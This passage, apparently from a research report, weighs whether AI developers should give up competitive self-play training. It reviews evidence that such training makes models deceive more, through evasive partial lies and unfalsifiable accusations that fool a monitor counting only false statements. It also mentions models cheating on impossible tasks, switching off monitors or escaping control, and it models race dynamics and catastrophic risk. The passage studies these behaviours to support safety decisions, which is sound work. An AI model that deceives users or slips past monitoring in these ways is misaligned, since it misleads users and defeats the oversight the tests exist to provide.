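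Models without such training, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, already averaged between 1.1 and 1.4, where 1 means misleading but technically true. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also note that the self-play model's messages stayed bland while its offers became more extreme. The judge may have marked the model down for greedy offers as well as for false statements. The researchers measured honesty only in the bargaining game and did not train a comparison model with a non-competitive reward.

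He and colleagues did test honesty outside the games used in training. They first taught Qwen3-4B to imitate stronger models' winning turns in three hidden-role games, then trained it with RL to win those games against Gemma-3-27B. Afterwards they tested it on AI-LieDar, a set of conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a faulty zipper on a product.

| Stage of training | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright lie |
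|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitation | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 240 RL updates | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

RL made outright lies less common and evasions more common. The share of truthful answers did not change significantly, but with only 290 conversations, the test could easily miss a change of five percentage points.

The model's style of deception did seem to carry over. In the games, it made fewer statements it knew to be false, but it more often accused players it knew to be innocent, and the game record cannot disprove those accusations. A monitor that counts only false statements would have recorded an improvement in both settings.

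Training on the games improved the model's deception only against Gemma, its training opponent. When the model played a hidden role, its win rate against Gemma rose from 51.9% after imitation to 74.4% after 180 RL updates, but its win rate against an unfamiliar model stayed at 37.5%. The skill may have failed to transfer because the model was small or because it trained against only one opponent. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model learned sophisticated persuasion and also did well against stronger negotiators that were not used in its training.

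He and colleagues did not train a copy of the model with the same amount of RL on non-competitive tasks, so their result can't separate the effect of competing from the effect of RL in general. On the evidence so far, training a model to win by talking can make it less honest within the task. Nobody has shown that having an opponent causes this, or that competitive training harms a model's other work more than substitute training would.

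### The experiment a developer should run

A developer can directly test how much risk competitive training adds by training three copies of one saved model, each in a different way. It should also test a fourth copy that gets no further training. El and Zou's sales task is a good starting point because removing the opponent changes nothing else about the task.

| Arm | Task | What earns the reward |
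|---|---|---|
| Contest | Write a sales pitch against a copy of the model | Customers prefer the pitch to the copy's |
| Fixed standard | Write the same pitch alone | Customers' rating reaches a set mark |
| Substitute | Solve programming and mathematics problems | The answer is correct |
| No further training | None | None |

Subtracting the harm in the substitute arm from the harm in the contest arm gives the harm that abstention would prevent. Subtracting the harm in the fixed-standard arm instead gives the part due to having an opponent. About half the pitches win in a contest between equals, so the developer should keep adjusting the pass mark in the fixed-standard arm to let half pass there too. Otherwise, the model in one arm would earn rewards more often and learn faster.

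A developer that wants to train on bargaining should add it as a second task. Bargaining needs another party, so the control arm for that task should reward the total gain to both sides instead of the model's own share.

Each trained arm gets the same number of updates, amount of generated text and computing time. Models trained on equal budgets may still differ in ability, so the developer should save several versions from each run and also compare versions from different arms that score the same on a general ability test. Every version should then go through the developer's normal safety training, because users only use the model after that.

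Ten runs per trained arm would be a reasonable start. If the rate of lying varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of two points, ten runs per arm are enough to estimate the difference between two arms to within about 1.9 points, compared with about 2.9 points for five runs. El and Zou needed one or two GPU-hours per run, so 30 such runs would take at most 60 GPU-hours. RL would take more: at the 192 GPU-hours that Miceli-Barone and colleagues used for each of their longest runs, 30 runs would take about 5,800. The developer should then repeat both the contest and the substitute arms on the largest model its compute allows, since an 8-billion-parameter model may be too weak to show the behaviour that matters.

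Most of the behavioural tests should have nothing to do with selling. *The Point of No Return* (2026) provides five situations in which deception would help the model but no prompt asks for it, including giving directions through a maze and recommending investments. The developer could add ordinary assistant work by using conversations like those in AI-LieDar, and count partial lies separately. To cover the problem OpenAI found, the developer should include tasks that are impossible to complete properly and record whether the model admits failure or cheats. To cover Ngo's worry about power, the developer should offer the model access or permissions that the task doesn't need.

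Software should check factual claims wherever possible. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) does this in a simulated market by comparing agents' claims with the simulator's records. Where a language model has to judge, the experimental arm each conversation came from should be hidden from it, and people should recheck a sample of its verdicts. With at least 1,000 conversations per run and a lying rate near 10%, sampling error would be about one percentage point.

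Before training starts, the developer should set a threshold for allowing competitive training. One workable rule is to allow it only if, on every test, the 95% interval for the difference between the arms (contest minus substitute) lies entirely below three points. With ten runs per arm, a measured difference of 0.8 points would give an interval from −1.1 to 2.7, and the training could go ahead. A difference of 2 points would give 0.1 to 3.9, so the developer would forgo the training unless further runs brought the whole interval below three points.

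The limit of three percentage points is a value judgement. In a million conversations where a model could gain by lying, it allows up to 30,000 extra lies, and a developer with many users might want a stricter limit. The limit for severe acts, such as switching off a monitor, should be far stricter. Testing for them also takes many more trials, because even if a model never does such a thing in 10,000 trials, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000.

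The fixed-standard arm shows what the rule should ban. If its models lie as much as those in the contest arm, and both lie more than the substitute models, the problem is rewarding persuasion, and a clause about opponents would not address it. If only the contest models lie more, the clause bans the right thing. If the models in all three arms lie equally often, abstention would do little for honesty, and the developer would need some other reason to accept the loss of capability.

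## Measuring the capability given up

To measure the tax on abstaining, a developer compares two models that cost the same to build, one with competitive training and one with the best substitute training. If their scores on the same test are $S_C$ and $S_S$, the tax is

$$T = S_C - S_S$$

Papers on competitive training usually lead with a different figure, the gain over the model as it stood before training. If that starting score is $S_0$, the gain has two parts:

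$$S_C - S_0 = (S_C - S_S) + (S_S - S_0)$$

The second part is the capability the substitute would have added, so comparing competitive training with no training overstates the loss by that amount. If the substitute scores higher than competitive training, a sensible developer would have chosen it anyway, and abstaining gives up no capability.

Safety researchers often calculate an alignment tax differently, by subtracting a model's score after safety training from its score before, as Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*. This formula suits training that reduces an ability the model already had, but abstention takes nothing away from an existing model. If a developer spent its budget on other useful training, its model would improve and the formula would give a negative tax, even if competitive training would have improved the model more.

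The two methods also have to be compared using equal resources. Competitive training needs games, opponents and many more generated moves than a short course of imitation does, and a comparison that leaves these out makes competitive training look better than it is.

### What GameSmith's scores imply

GameSmith (October 2026) is the most useful published case because Li and colleagues also trained models on ordinary reasoning problems. Their main model was Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model with four billion parameters.

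SPIRAL's three games became templates for games about placing marks on a grid, betting on hidden cards and trading resources. GPT-5 then generated 80 new games across these templates. In one, the player who completes a line loses, and in another, a hand of cards is worth the sum of its ranks modulo some number. Of the 80 games, 26 ended up in the collection. Changing the symbols, rules and sizes of those 26 and the original three gave 336 variants.

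Training had two stages. First, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, played the games against itself, and the small model learned to imitate its reasoning and moves, a method called distillation. Then the small model learned by self-play RL.

With so many variants, a training run meets each one only a few times, so SPIRAL's method of keeping a separate average reward for each game and seat becomes unreliable. Li and colleagues replaced it with a baseline called CRAB. The model plays each chosen variant five times per update. For each play, CRAB takes the average result $\bar{y}$ of the other plays from that seat, $K$ in number, and combines it with a prediction $m$, which comes from a simple statistical model of how rules, size and seat have affected results across the whole collection:

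$$b = \frac{K\bar{y} + \kappa m}{K + \kappa}$$

The main runs set $\kappa$ to 4, so with four other plays the two estimates count equally. If those plays were three wins and a loss, their average is 0.5. With a prediction of 0.1, the baseline is 0.3, and a win counts as $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$. A further adjustment allows for how good the player's position was at each move.

Li and colleagues scored every model on 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

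| Model | Before training | Distilled on non-game problems | Distilled on GameSmith games | Then self-play with CRAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

For the four-billion-parameter model, the naive estimate of the loss is 19.4 points (64.9 − 45.5). But non-game problems alone raised the score by 15.3 points. At the distillation stage, where the versions with and without games had the same teacher and the same amount of text, the version with games scored only 1.7 points higher.

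After self-play the gap is 4.1 points, but only one side of the comparison received this second stage of training. Averaged over the four models, a self-play run took about 760 GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour) and a distillation run about 23. Li and colleagues did not run RL on non-game problems, so their results don't show how much of the gap it would have closed with the same computing time. On these scores, the loss is at most 4.1 points, because a developer could stop training at 60.8.

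The scoring also favored self-play. Li and colleagues picked the self-play figures from several versions saved during each run, but scored the distilled models only at the end. Chance also affects the results. Two self-play runs that differed only in how they set $\kappa$ were up to 1.7 points apart at the same stage of training, which is as large as the gap at the distillation stage. Chance alone is a less likely explanation because training on games scored higher than training on non-game problems for three of the four models. On Mistral-Nemo, games scored 5.8 points lower, so abstaining would have given up no capability there.

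How much capability a developer gives up also depends on the wording of its rule. The third clause proposed earlier bans imitating a model that the developer rewarded for beating others. It allows the distillation stage because Qwen3-32B only played the games, and Li and colleagues did not reward it for beating others. The best permitted score for the four-billion-parameter model is then 62.5, so the developer loses at most 2.4 points. The loss is at most 2.8 points for the eight-billion-parameter Qwen model and at most 0.3 for GLM-4-9B.

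These figures could grow as methods improve. With SPIRAL's older baseline, self-play on the same games raised the smallest model's score only from 62.5 to 62.7, so almost all of the 2.4-point gain came from a better way of estimating rewards.

To find out what a model learns from the games, Li and colleagues deleted the teacher's reasoning from the game records and kept only its moves. The distilled model's score fell to 28.8, well below its score before training. It had learned to answer immediately, without reasoning. Most of the benefit therefore comes from copying a stronger model's reasoning, which a model can also do with non-game problems.

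At the distillation stage, the games' advantage was in mathematics, where the smallest model scored 5.1 points higher with games than with non-game problems. This is odd, since 43% of the non-game data was competition mathematics. Li and colleagues point out that scoring their card and trading games takes a lot of arithmetic, which may explain the result. Another possibility is that the non-game data, assembled from eight existing datasets, was not very good. A developer choosing its own substitute could probably do better, which would reduce the capability given up.

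### Imitation and self-play in SPIRAL

SPIRAL compared self-play with imitation alone. Liu and colleagues had Qwen3-32B play SPIRAL's three games against itself, kept 25,000 winning games and trained smaller models to imitate them. They trained other copies of the smaller models by self-play on the same games. The scores are averages over eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

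| Model | Before training | Imitating wins | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

On the first model, self-play scored 10.5 points higher than no training but only 4.8 points higher than imitation. Training on more than twice as many games to imitate did not narrow that gap. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that RL itself produces the extra improvement, and they may be right. They did not compare self-play with RL on ordinary problems, so the 4.8 points could come from RL in general and not from having an opponent.

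Li and colleagues later ran the SPIRAL recipe on models already trained to imitate play in the same three games. It added 1.9 points to Qwen3-4B-Base, 0.4 to the eight-billion-parameter version, 0.2 to Mistral-Nemo and 1.1 to GLM-4-9B. The tests and settings differ from SPIRAL's, but the drop from 10.5 points to 1.9 suggests that imitation could have produced much of the original gain with fewer resources.

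Training against a fixed opponent was not an adequate substitute for training against one that was also learning. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on poker alone, and its average reasoning score was 43.4 with self-play, 33.4 against a fixed Gemini model and 29.6 against a fixed Mistral model. Both scores from fixed opponents were lower than the model's score before training. The model trained against Gemini went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5% of them, so it learned to beat that opponent without getting better at reasoning. The third clause would ban this training too, because the training rewards the model for making another model lose.

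### Games without an opponent to beat

If the benefit of competitive training comes from practising on games, a cooperative game might also provide it. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024), Liao, Tomlin and Klein tested self-play with different objectives. Two copies of a model divided a set of items that each copy valued differently, under scoring rules that made them partners, rivals or something in between. Over several rounds, the models were trained to imitate their own best games. Scores rose 14- to 17-fold with cooperative and mixed objectives. Self-play evidently works without opposed interests, although this result concerns skill at the game itself.

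Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) used *MARS*, a system they later renamed MARSHAL, to measure how training on games carries over to other tests. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B on tic-tac-toe, miniature poker, a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi, or all three. In Hanabi, both players score a point whenever either plays a card successfully. They then gave each model seven sets of mathematics, science and knowledge questions. Each model answered them alone, in a system where copies debate each other (MAD), and in one where copies work together (AutoGen).

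| Training | Alone | Debating | Working together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on games | 60.74 | 72.45 | 79.14 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 63.54 | 75.01 | 80.15 |
| Poker | 61.38 | 74.54 | 81.54 |
| Cooperative Hanabi | 62.05 | 73.70 | 81.54 |
| All three | 62.79 | 75.96 | 82.15 |

A developer that allowed training only on the cooperative game, Hanabi, would give up about 1.5 points on questions answered alone, 2.3 in debate and 0.6 in teamwork, compared with the best of these trained models. Even these differences are uncertain. Tic-tac-toe's entire lead over Hanabi on questions answered alone comes from one 40-question mathematics test, where the tic-tac-toe model got five more right. Without that test, Hanabi is slightly ahead. Yuan and colleagues also found that a model trained only on tic-tac-toe improved at Hanabi, which suggests that the two games train some of the same skills.

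A developer could also have a specialized program compete in place of the language model. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) describes game-playing networks trained by self-play on four board games, including Connect Four. At each position, the network searches through possible moves and replies, and software turns the search into written reasoning. The language model learns from this text and never competes.

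The third clause would still forbid this method, because the language model copies a system that the developer trained to win. It would allow the control, in which a simple program that followed fixed rules of thumb replaced the network as teacher. Molfetta and colleagues otherwise kept the training procedure the same and gave every version 1,000 updates. The scores are averages over six mathematics tests.

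| Model | Before training | Rule-based teacher | Self-play teacher | Difference between teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 | 33.9 | 36.6 | +2.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 48.3 | 51.0 | 51.4 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 74.9 | 74.9 | 75.0 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 19.3 | 19.2 | −0.1 |

For the smallest model, the naive loss is 12.5 points and the loss against the rule-based teacher is 2.7. The other models would lose almost nothing. The comparison also leaves out the resources used to train the game-playing networks, which the rule-based teacher does not need.

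### Self-play against other reinforcement learning

All of these substitutes involve imitation or another game. A large developer would more likely spend the money on extra RL with checkable tasks, so the most relevant comparison is between that and competitive RL.

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, studied Absolute Zero Reasoner, a system in which one model both writes programming tasks and solves them. They compared three- and seven-billion-parameter models with the same models before self-play, using pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct.

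Self-play helped when the models had few attempts, but with many attempts the original models caught up and seemed to pull slightly ahead. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 20% to 40% per attempt. With 16 attempts, the untrained model already succeeds at least once 97% of the time, so training can add little. This would mean that self-play mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do, which is also a known effect of ordinary RL. A developer that abstains could recover some of the loss by letting its model make more attempts wherever it can check which one is right, though each answer would cost more.

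Chae and colleagues argue that self-play cannot produce a solution that the original model assigned zero probability. The argument is formally sound, but language models assign at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so we can infer little from it about what long training can achieve in practice.

The paper also compares self-play models with publicly available models trained by ordinary RL and by imitation. Self-play left 45.7% of the larger model's parameters unchanged, a share between those of the other two methods. The models came from different teams with different budgets, so the comparison can't measure the capability given up.

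One of their experiments does measure the capability lost under a milder rule. In Absolute Zero, the task writer gets a higher reward the more often the solver fails, provided the task is neither impossible nor trivial. Chae and colleagues changed the reward so that it peaked when the solver succeeded half the time, much like the alternative suggested earlier for task-writing models. Final accuracy on their validation tests fell by 2%. This was one comparison in one system, though another team has used a similar reward successfully. The result suggests that a developer can remove the incentive to defeat the solver and keep most of the benefit of self-play.

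The strongest evidence of a real loss comes from software. Wei and colleagues, whose model plants bugs and then repairs them, reported gains of 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two tests of fixing problems in real programs. They also ran ordinary RL on problems with descriptions and tests written by people, and self-play outperformed it throughout training. The capability given up is therefore less than 10.4 points but apparently above zero, on work that developers care about much more than board games. Wei and colleagues did not test a bug writer rewarded only for valid and varied bugs. A developer forgoing competitive training would most want to try this substitute, since it also removes the need for people to write the problems.

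### Stronger models and other skills

Frontier models are far larger than the models in these experiments and have already had a great deal of RL. In the experiments, models that started out stronger usually gained less. SPIRAL added 10.5 points to an untrained base model but 1.4 to DeepSeek's distilled model, which had learned from a model trained extensively by RL. The self-play teacher added 2.7 points to a weak model and 0.1 to a stronger one that could reason at length. Some gains are also easy for a base model, such as learning to finish its reasoning and state a clear answer, and almost any decent training will supply them. If competitive training offered only the gains from small games, a frontier developer would lose very little by giving it up.

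But a frontier developer would use harder contests than tic-tac-toe, and could use far more computing time than the 200 to 400 updates in these studies took. Models also stop learning from simple games once they have mastered them, and might keep learning from richer contests for much longer. On SPIRAL's three games, Li and colleagues saw the share of draws rise from about 10% to between 25% and 31% during training, while on the larger collection it stayed at 15% or below. Variety also helped at the distillation stage. Going from 4 families of games to 23 raised the average score from 59.1 to 63.5 with the amount of training data held fixed.

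The capability loss could also grow over time, because a developer that has used up its best checkable tasks will gain less from each additional month of ordinary RL, while self-play keeps supplying new challenges. The bug-planting results are consistent with this already mattering in programming. Nobody has published a comparison at frontier scale, so a leading developer could lose more than the small-model figures indicate.

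The loss would probably be largest in skills that involve an opponent. Liu and colleagues tested their models against Gemini 2.0 Flash on larger versions of the training games. The self-play model won 36.1% of these games and the imitation model 18.4%, so an abstaining developer would give up almost 18 points in win rate, compared with 4.8 points on the reasoning tests. The gap was wider in the larger negotiation game, where the models won 31.0% and 8.7%. Molfetta and colleagues saw the same pattern on board games that their models had not trained on. With reasoning on, the self-play teacher's student won 62.7% of games and the rule-based teacher's student 55.8%, although their mathematics scores were almost equal.

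GameSmith is an exception. Its distilled model won 39.7% of matches against a fixed opponent on unfamiliar variants before self-play, and 42.5% afterwards. Imitating a strong player on many different games seems to have taught the model most of what self-play would have.

The commercially useful skills at risk are bargaining, strategy under hidden information and attacking computer systems. Some developers may be content to lose these, since they overlap with the skills that developers forgo competitive training to avoid. Resistance to attack should suffer less, because developers can still train a product against a separate attacker under the third clause.

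### From points to months

A difference in test scores means little to someone deciding how far behind its rivals a company should be willing to fall. A developer can convert the difference into time by estimating how long the industry takes to improve by the same amount.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it reported that the best score on this index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A loss of $T$ index points therefore corresponds to a delay of

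$$\text{months} = \frac{12\,T}{14}$$

One point is about 0.9 months and three points about 2.6.

A developer can't use the small-model results in this formula, because GameSmith's 4.1 points are percentage points of correct answers on 13 tests, and the index has its own scale. A result from a four-billion-parameter model is also weak evidence of how much the same training would raise a leading model's score on the index. To use the formula, a developer has to build both versions of its own model and score each on the tests the index combines.

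Progress has recently been faster than the trend. The Epoch Brief of November 11, 2026 reported a score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous record. When progress is faster, the same loss in points corresponds to less time. At twice the trend, three points would be 1.3 months.

The formula also applies only if the loss happens once. If competitive training let rivals improve by 15 points a year while the abstaining developer continued at 14, the gap would start at zero and widen by a point every year. A single experiment cannot show whether the gap is fixed or growing, so the developer needs to measure the loss at several training budgets. The effect of a delay on overall risk depends on how rivals respond.

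### Running the ablation

An ablation removes one component of a system to see what it contributed. Here, that component is the share of the training budget the developer would spend on competition. No company would train a general-purpose model on contests alone, so the test should replace part of the model's normal RL with contests and leave the rest unchanged.

The developer starts every version from the same saved model, which has already been through most of its usual RL. Each version then spends the last tenth of the RL budget differently:

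| Version | Use of the last tenth of the budget |
|---|---|
| Competitive | The best contests the developer can build, with self-play |
| Ordinary substitute | More programming, mathematics and office tasks with checkable results |
| Permitted games | Cooperative games, plus imitation of a teacher that the developer did not train to win |
| Stopped early | Nothing |

The "stopped early" version shows how much of the apparent loss comes from less training. The developer should subtract the score of the better of the two permitted versions. To avoid rewarding luck, it should choose between them on one set of tests and calculate the tax on another. It should also choose among saved versions by the same rule in every run, either taking the best on the first set of tests or always taking the last.

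The budget should cover everything, including generating moves, training opponents, writing games and abandoned runs. Self-play and its substitute also need equal tuning. If one team spends three months perfecting self-play and another sets up the substitute in an afternoon, the result will mostly reflect the difference in effort. It would help if the team responsible for ordinary RL designed the substitute and had the same number of trial runs.

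Repeats matter here as much as in the honesty experiment, because the differences are likely to be small. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, ten runs of each version estimate the difference to within about 0.9 points. At 760 GPU-hours per self-play run, the figure for GameSmith, ten runs of each of the two versions would take about 15,000 GPU-hours, which a large company could manage for a small model. The developer should repeat the comparison on at least two larger models, with fewer runs, and check whether the gap grows or shrinks with size. It should also try using 3% and 30% of the RL budget instead of 10%. If the gap keeps widening as the budget rises, the substitute may be running out of useful tasks.

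The developer should again score each version after the usual safety training. It should report the overall index and separate scores for software, mathematics, science, long office tasks, negotiation and computer security, because an average could hide a large loss in one of them. It should also record attempts and cost per solved task, in case the abstaining version can match its rival just by trying more often.

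Suppose ten runs of each version give an estimated capability loss of 1.0 index point, plus or minus 0.9. The developer should plan for a loss anywhere between 0.1 and 1.9 points, or up to about 1.6 months of progress at the trend rate, and should not treat a result close to zero as proof that abstaining gives up no capability. It should run its honesty tests on the same models. Otherwise it could weigh the capability gained from one kind of competitive training against the harm done by another.

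## Working out whether abstaining alone lowers total risk

A developer can use the honesty tests and the ablation to estimate how abstaining would affect its own models. Total risk also depends on its rivals, which may be less careful and would gain influence if the developer fell behind.

### The case against acting alone

Anthropic opens its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which covers catastrophic risks, by arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others kept training and releasing models without strong ones. In that case, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

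The loss of safety research could do the most damage. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need such models to study it. A developer that falls behind also earns less money to fund this research, attracts fewer good researchers and has less influence when governments write rules. Meanwhile, the companies least worried about the technique keep using it.

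Quartz (2026) reported in June that Anthropic also argues a pause by one lab would change who leads the field without starting the wider deliberation Anthropic thinks is necessary. It thinks a credible slowdown needs several well-resourced labs in different countries to stop under the same conditions, and each must be able to verify that the others have stopped.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applied similar reasoning to countries in September 2026. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He also said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". If he is right about how bad that would be, even a small chance that a pause would let China pull ahead outweighs a modest gain in the safety of American models.

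*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, an online essay, goes further and argues that no rational country or company would pause, however dangerous it thinks the technology. In its account, promises to cooperate usually hold because anyone who cheats suffers for it later. But the first to build superintelligence might win permanently, after which no one could punish it, and its rivals could not tell its secret work from ordinary research. The essay concludes that pausing has the worse possible outcome, because a country or company that pauses may lose forever to a cheat, while one that cheats risks only a limited penalty. One reader replied that the cheat can also lose everything, if the AI it builds takes control. Racing then has a catastrophic worst case too, so the essay's conclusion no longer follows.

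### The case for acting alone

A safer model benefits its own users whatever rivals do. If abstaining lowers the rate of lying from 8% to 6%, as in the earlier example, the model will lie in 20,000 fewer of every million conversations where it could gain by lying.

Abstaining is also a costly signal, an action that others find believable because someone insincere would be unlikely to take it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor joined. They could say this without giving anything up, whereas a developer that gives up a useful training method shows that it takes the danger seriously enough to accept a loss. If its models stay competitive, rivals also learn that they could give up the method without losing much.

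Customers, employees and regulators can then ask the other companies why they still use the method, and legislators can point to a leading company that already does without it. Many people in the industry would be receptive. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) notes that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter in 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort on tools for pacing AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

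The worry about safety research also has a reply. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing itself weakens such research. Fierce competition shifts people and computing power towards capabilities, and some safety work, such as measuring what models can do, is useful only if capabilities stay within a range that researchers understand. A developer that keeps racing to protect its safety research may therefore end up with less of it.

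Bessent's premise about China has also become less certain. In November 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* reported his announcement that the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models and had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Sharing test methods is a much smaller step than slowing down, but it makes it harder to assume that nothing an American company does could influence China.

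### Displacement and imitation in numbers

Both sides make claims about the same few quantities, so a small model can show where they disagree. Suppose that one developer's models will eventually determine whether there is a catastrophe, and nobody yet knows whose. Let $w$ be the chance that they are the abstainer's, which is its share of influence. The probability of catastrophe is $a$ if they are the abstainer's and $b$ if they are a rival's. Before anyone abstains, total risk is

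$$wa + (1-w)b$$

Abstaining lowers the developer's own risk by $d$ and shifts a share $s$ of influence to its rivals, which is displacement. Rivals may also imitate it and lower their own risk by a fraction $m$ of the same cut. Total risk becomes

$$(w-s)(a-d) + (1-w+s)(b-md)$$

Subtracting the old total from the new one gives the change in risk:

$$-(w-s)d + s(b-a) - (1-w+s)md$$

The terms are, in order, the benefit from the abstainer's safer models, the harm from moving influence to riskier developers, and the benefit from imitation. A negative total means abstaining helps. The table uses invented values: the abstainer has 30% of the influence ($w=0.30$), its risk is 10% ($a=0.10$), its rivals' risk is 15% ($b=0.15$), and abstaining cuts its own risk by one percentage point ($d=0.01$).

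| Influence lost ($s$) | Imitation ($m$) | Safer models | Displacement | Imitation benefit | Change in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | −0.0027 | +0.0015 | 0 | −0.0012 |
| 0.05 | 0 | −0.0025 | +0.0025 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.06 | 0 | −0.0024 | +0.0030 | 0 | +0.0006 |
| 0.06 | 0.1 | −0.0024 | +0.0030 | −0.00076 | −0.00016 |

If no rivals imitate the developer, abstaining lowers total risk when the developer loses less than five points of influence and raises it when the loss is larger. At a loss of six points, rivals need to copy only about 8% of the cut to cancel the added risk, because they have most of the influence and even a small improvement in their models has a large effect on total risk.

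Setting the change to zero with $m=0$ gives the largest share of its own influence that the developer can afford to lose:

$$\frac{s}{w} = \frac{d}{(b-a)+d}$$

With these values, the answer is one sixth regardless of the developer's size. If its rivals are no riskier than it is, abstaining lowers total risk as long as the developer keeps any influence.

For displacement, $b$ is the risk of whichever developers gain the influence. The abstainer can lose ten points of influence before total risk rises if its users move to a company with a risk of 12%, but only 2.7 points if they move to one with a risk of 20%. Bessent in effect argues that China's $b$ is very high, say 50%, but customers who leave one American lab will probably go mostly to another. If 90% of the lost influence went to a company at 12% and the rest to one at 50%, the average risk would be 15.8% and the break-even loss would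 be 4.4 points, not far from the original five.

To use the model, a developer has to convert the months it would fall behind into a loss of influence. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) has a formula that can help. In the paper's economic model, labs race for a commercial prize, and each month of delay multiplies a lab's odds of winning by $e^{-0.075}$, or about 0.93. If influence follows the same rule, a developer that starts with 30% and falls 1.6 months behind, the upper end of the range in the ablation example, would drop to 27.5%. That loss of 2.5 points is half the break-even figure. The developer could fall about 3.4 months behind before abstaining raised total risk.

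This estimate is fragile because Gan chose the 0.075 figure so that the labs in the model would spend half their computing power on capability research, and did not measure it from market data. If influence were twice as sensitive to delay, the break-even point would be about 1.7 months.

A rival may also see that the abstainer has slowed and hurry to take advantage, which makes imitation negative. At a displacement of three points, the benefit of 0.0012 would disappear if each rival increased its risk by 16% of the abstainer's cut, or less than 0.2 percentage points.

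Effects outside the model could easily be larger than those in it. The benefit of 0.0012 is less than 1% of the initial total risk of 0.135. If the abstainer's lost safety research raised everyone's risk by 1%, abstaining would do more harm than good. If its example led a government to require measures that lowered everyone's risk by 1%, the benefit would more than double. The effects on research and policy therefore matter more than the direct effect on the abstainer's models, and they are the hardest to measure.

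### If any developer could cause the catastrophe

The model above has only one source of catastrophe, so a developer that loses influence also becomes less dangerous. That fits a race in which the winner gains lasting control. It fits less well if any company's AI models could escape and do irreversible damage, since one company's caution would not make another's AI models safer.

Suppose there are two developers, and $a$ and $b$ are now the chances that each one's models cause a catastrophe at all. If these chances are independent, total risk is

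$$1-(1-a)(1-b)$$

If the first developer's risk is 10% and the rival's is 15%, the total risk is 23.5%. If the first developer cuts its risk to 9%, the total falls to 22.65%. This calculation makes no adjustment for customers moving to the rival, because that does not by itself make the rival's models more dangerous. It does harm only if the rival uses its new revenue and influence in ways that raise its own risk. The rival's risk would have to rise from 15% to about 15.9% to cancel the benefit.

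Assuming independence probably overstates how much abstaining lowers risk, because developers use similar methods and may fail for the same reason. In the extreme case, the rival's models would cause a catastrophe in every situation in which the abstainer's would. Abstaining would then leave total risk unchanged at 0.15.

Gan also assumes that any lab can cause the catastrophe. In the main scenario, three labs each put half their computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one lab cuts its research almost to zero, the other two reduce their share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. A rule that made all three cut their research to the same level would lower the risk to 6%. One lab cutting alone therefore achieves 27% of the reduction that the rule would.

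Most of that benefit does not depend on the other labs slowing down too. If they had not slowed at all, Gan's formulas would still give a fall from 75% to about 61%. Their response adds the last four points. With three labs, if one slows slightly, the others slow too only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would have without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. All these figures come from an illustrative scenario, and a lab that almost stops capability research gives up far more than one training method.

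Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models risk as depending on how far the most capable firm is ahead of safety research. In this model, a trailing firm that holds back has no direct effect on risk, though it may make the leader feel able to slow down.

### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

These models build on one from *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), in which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman asked how careful competing teams would be if the first to build a powerful AI gained a great advantage.

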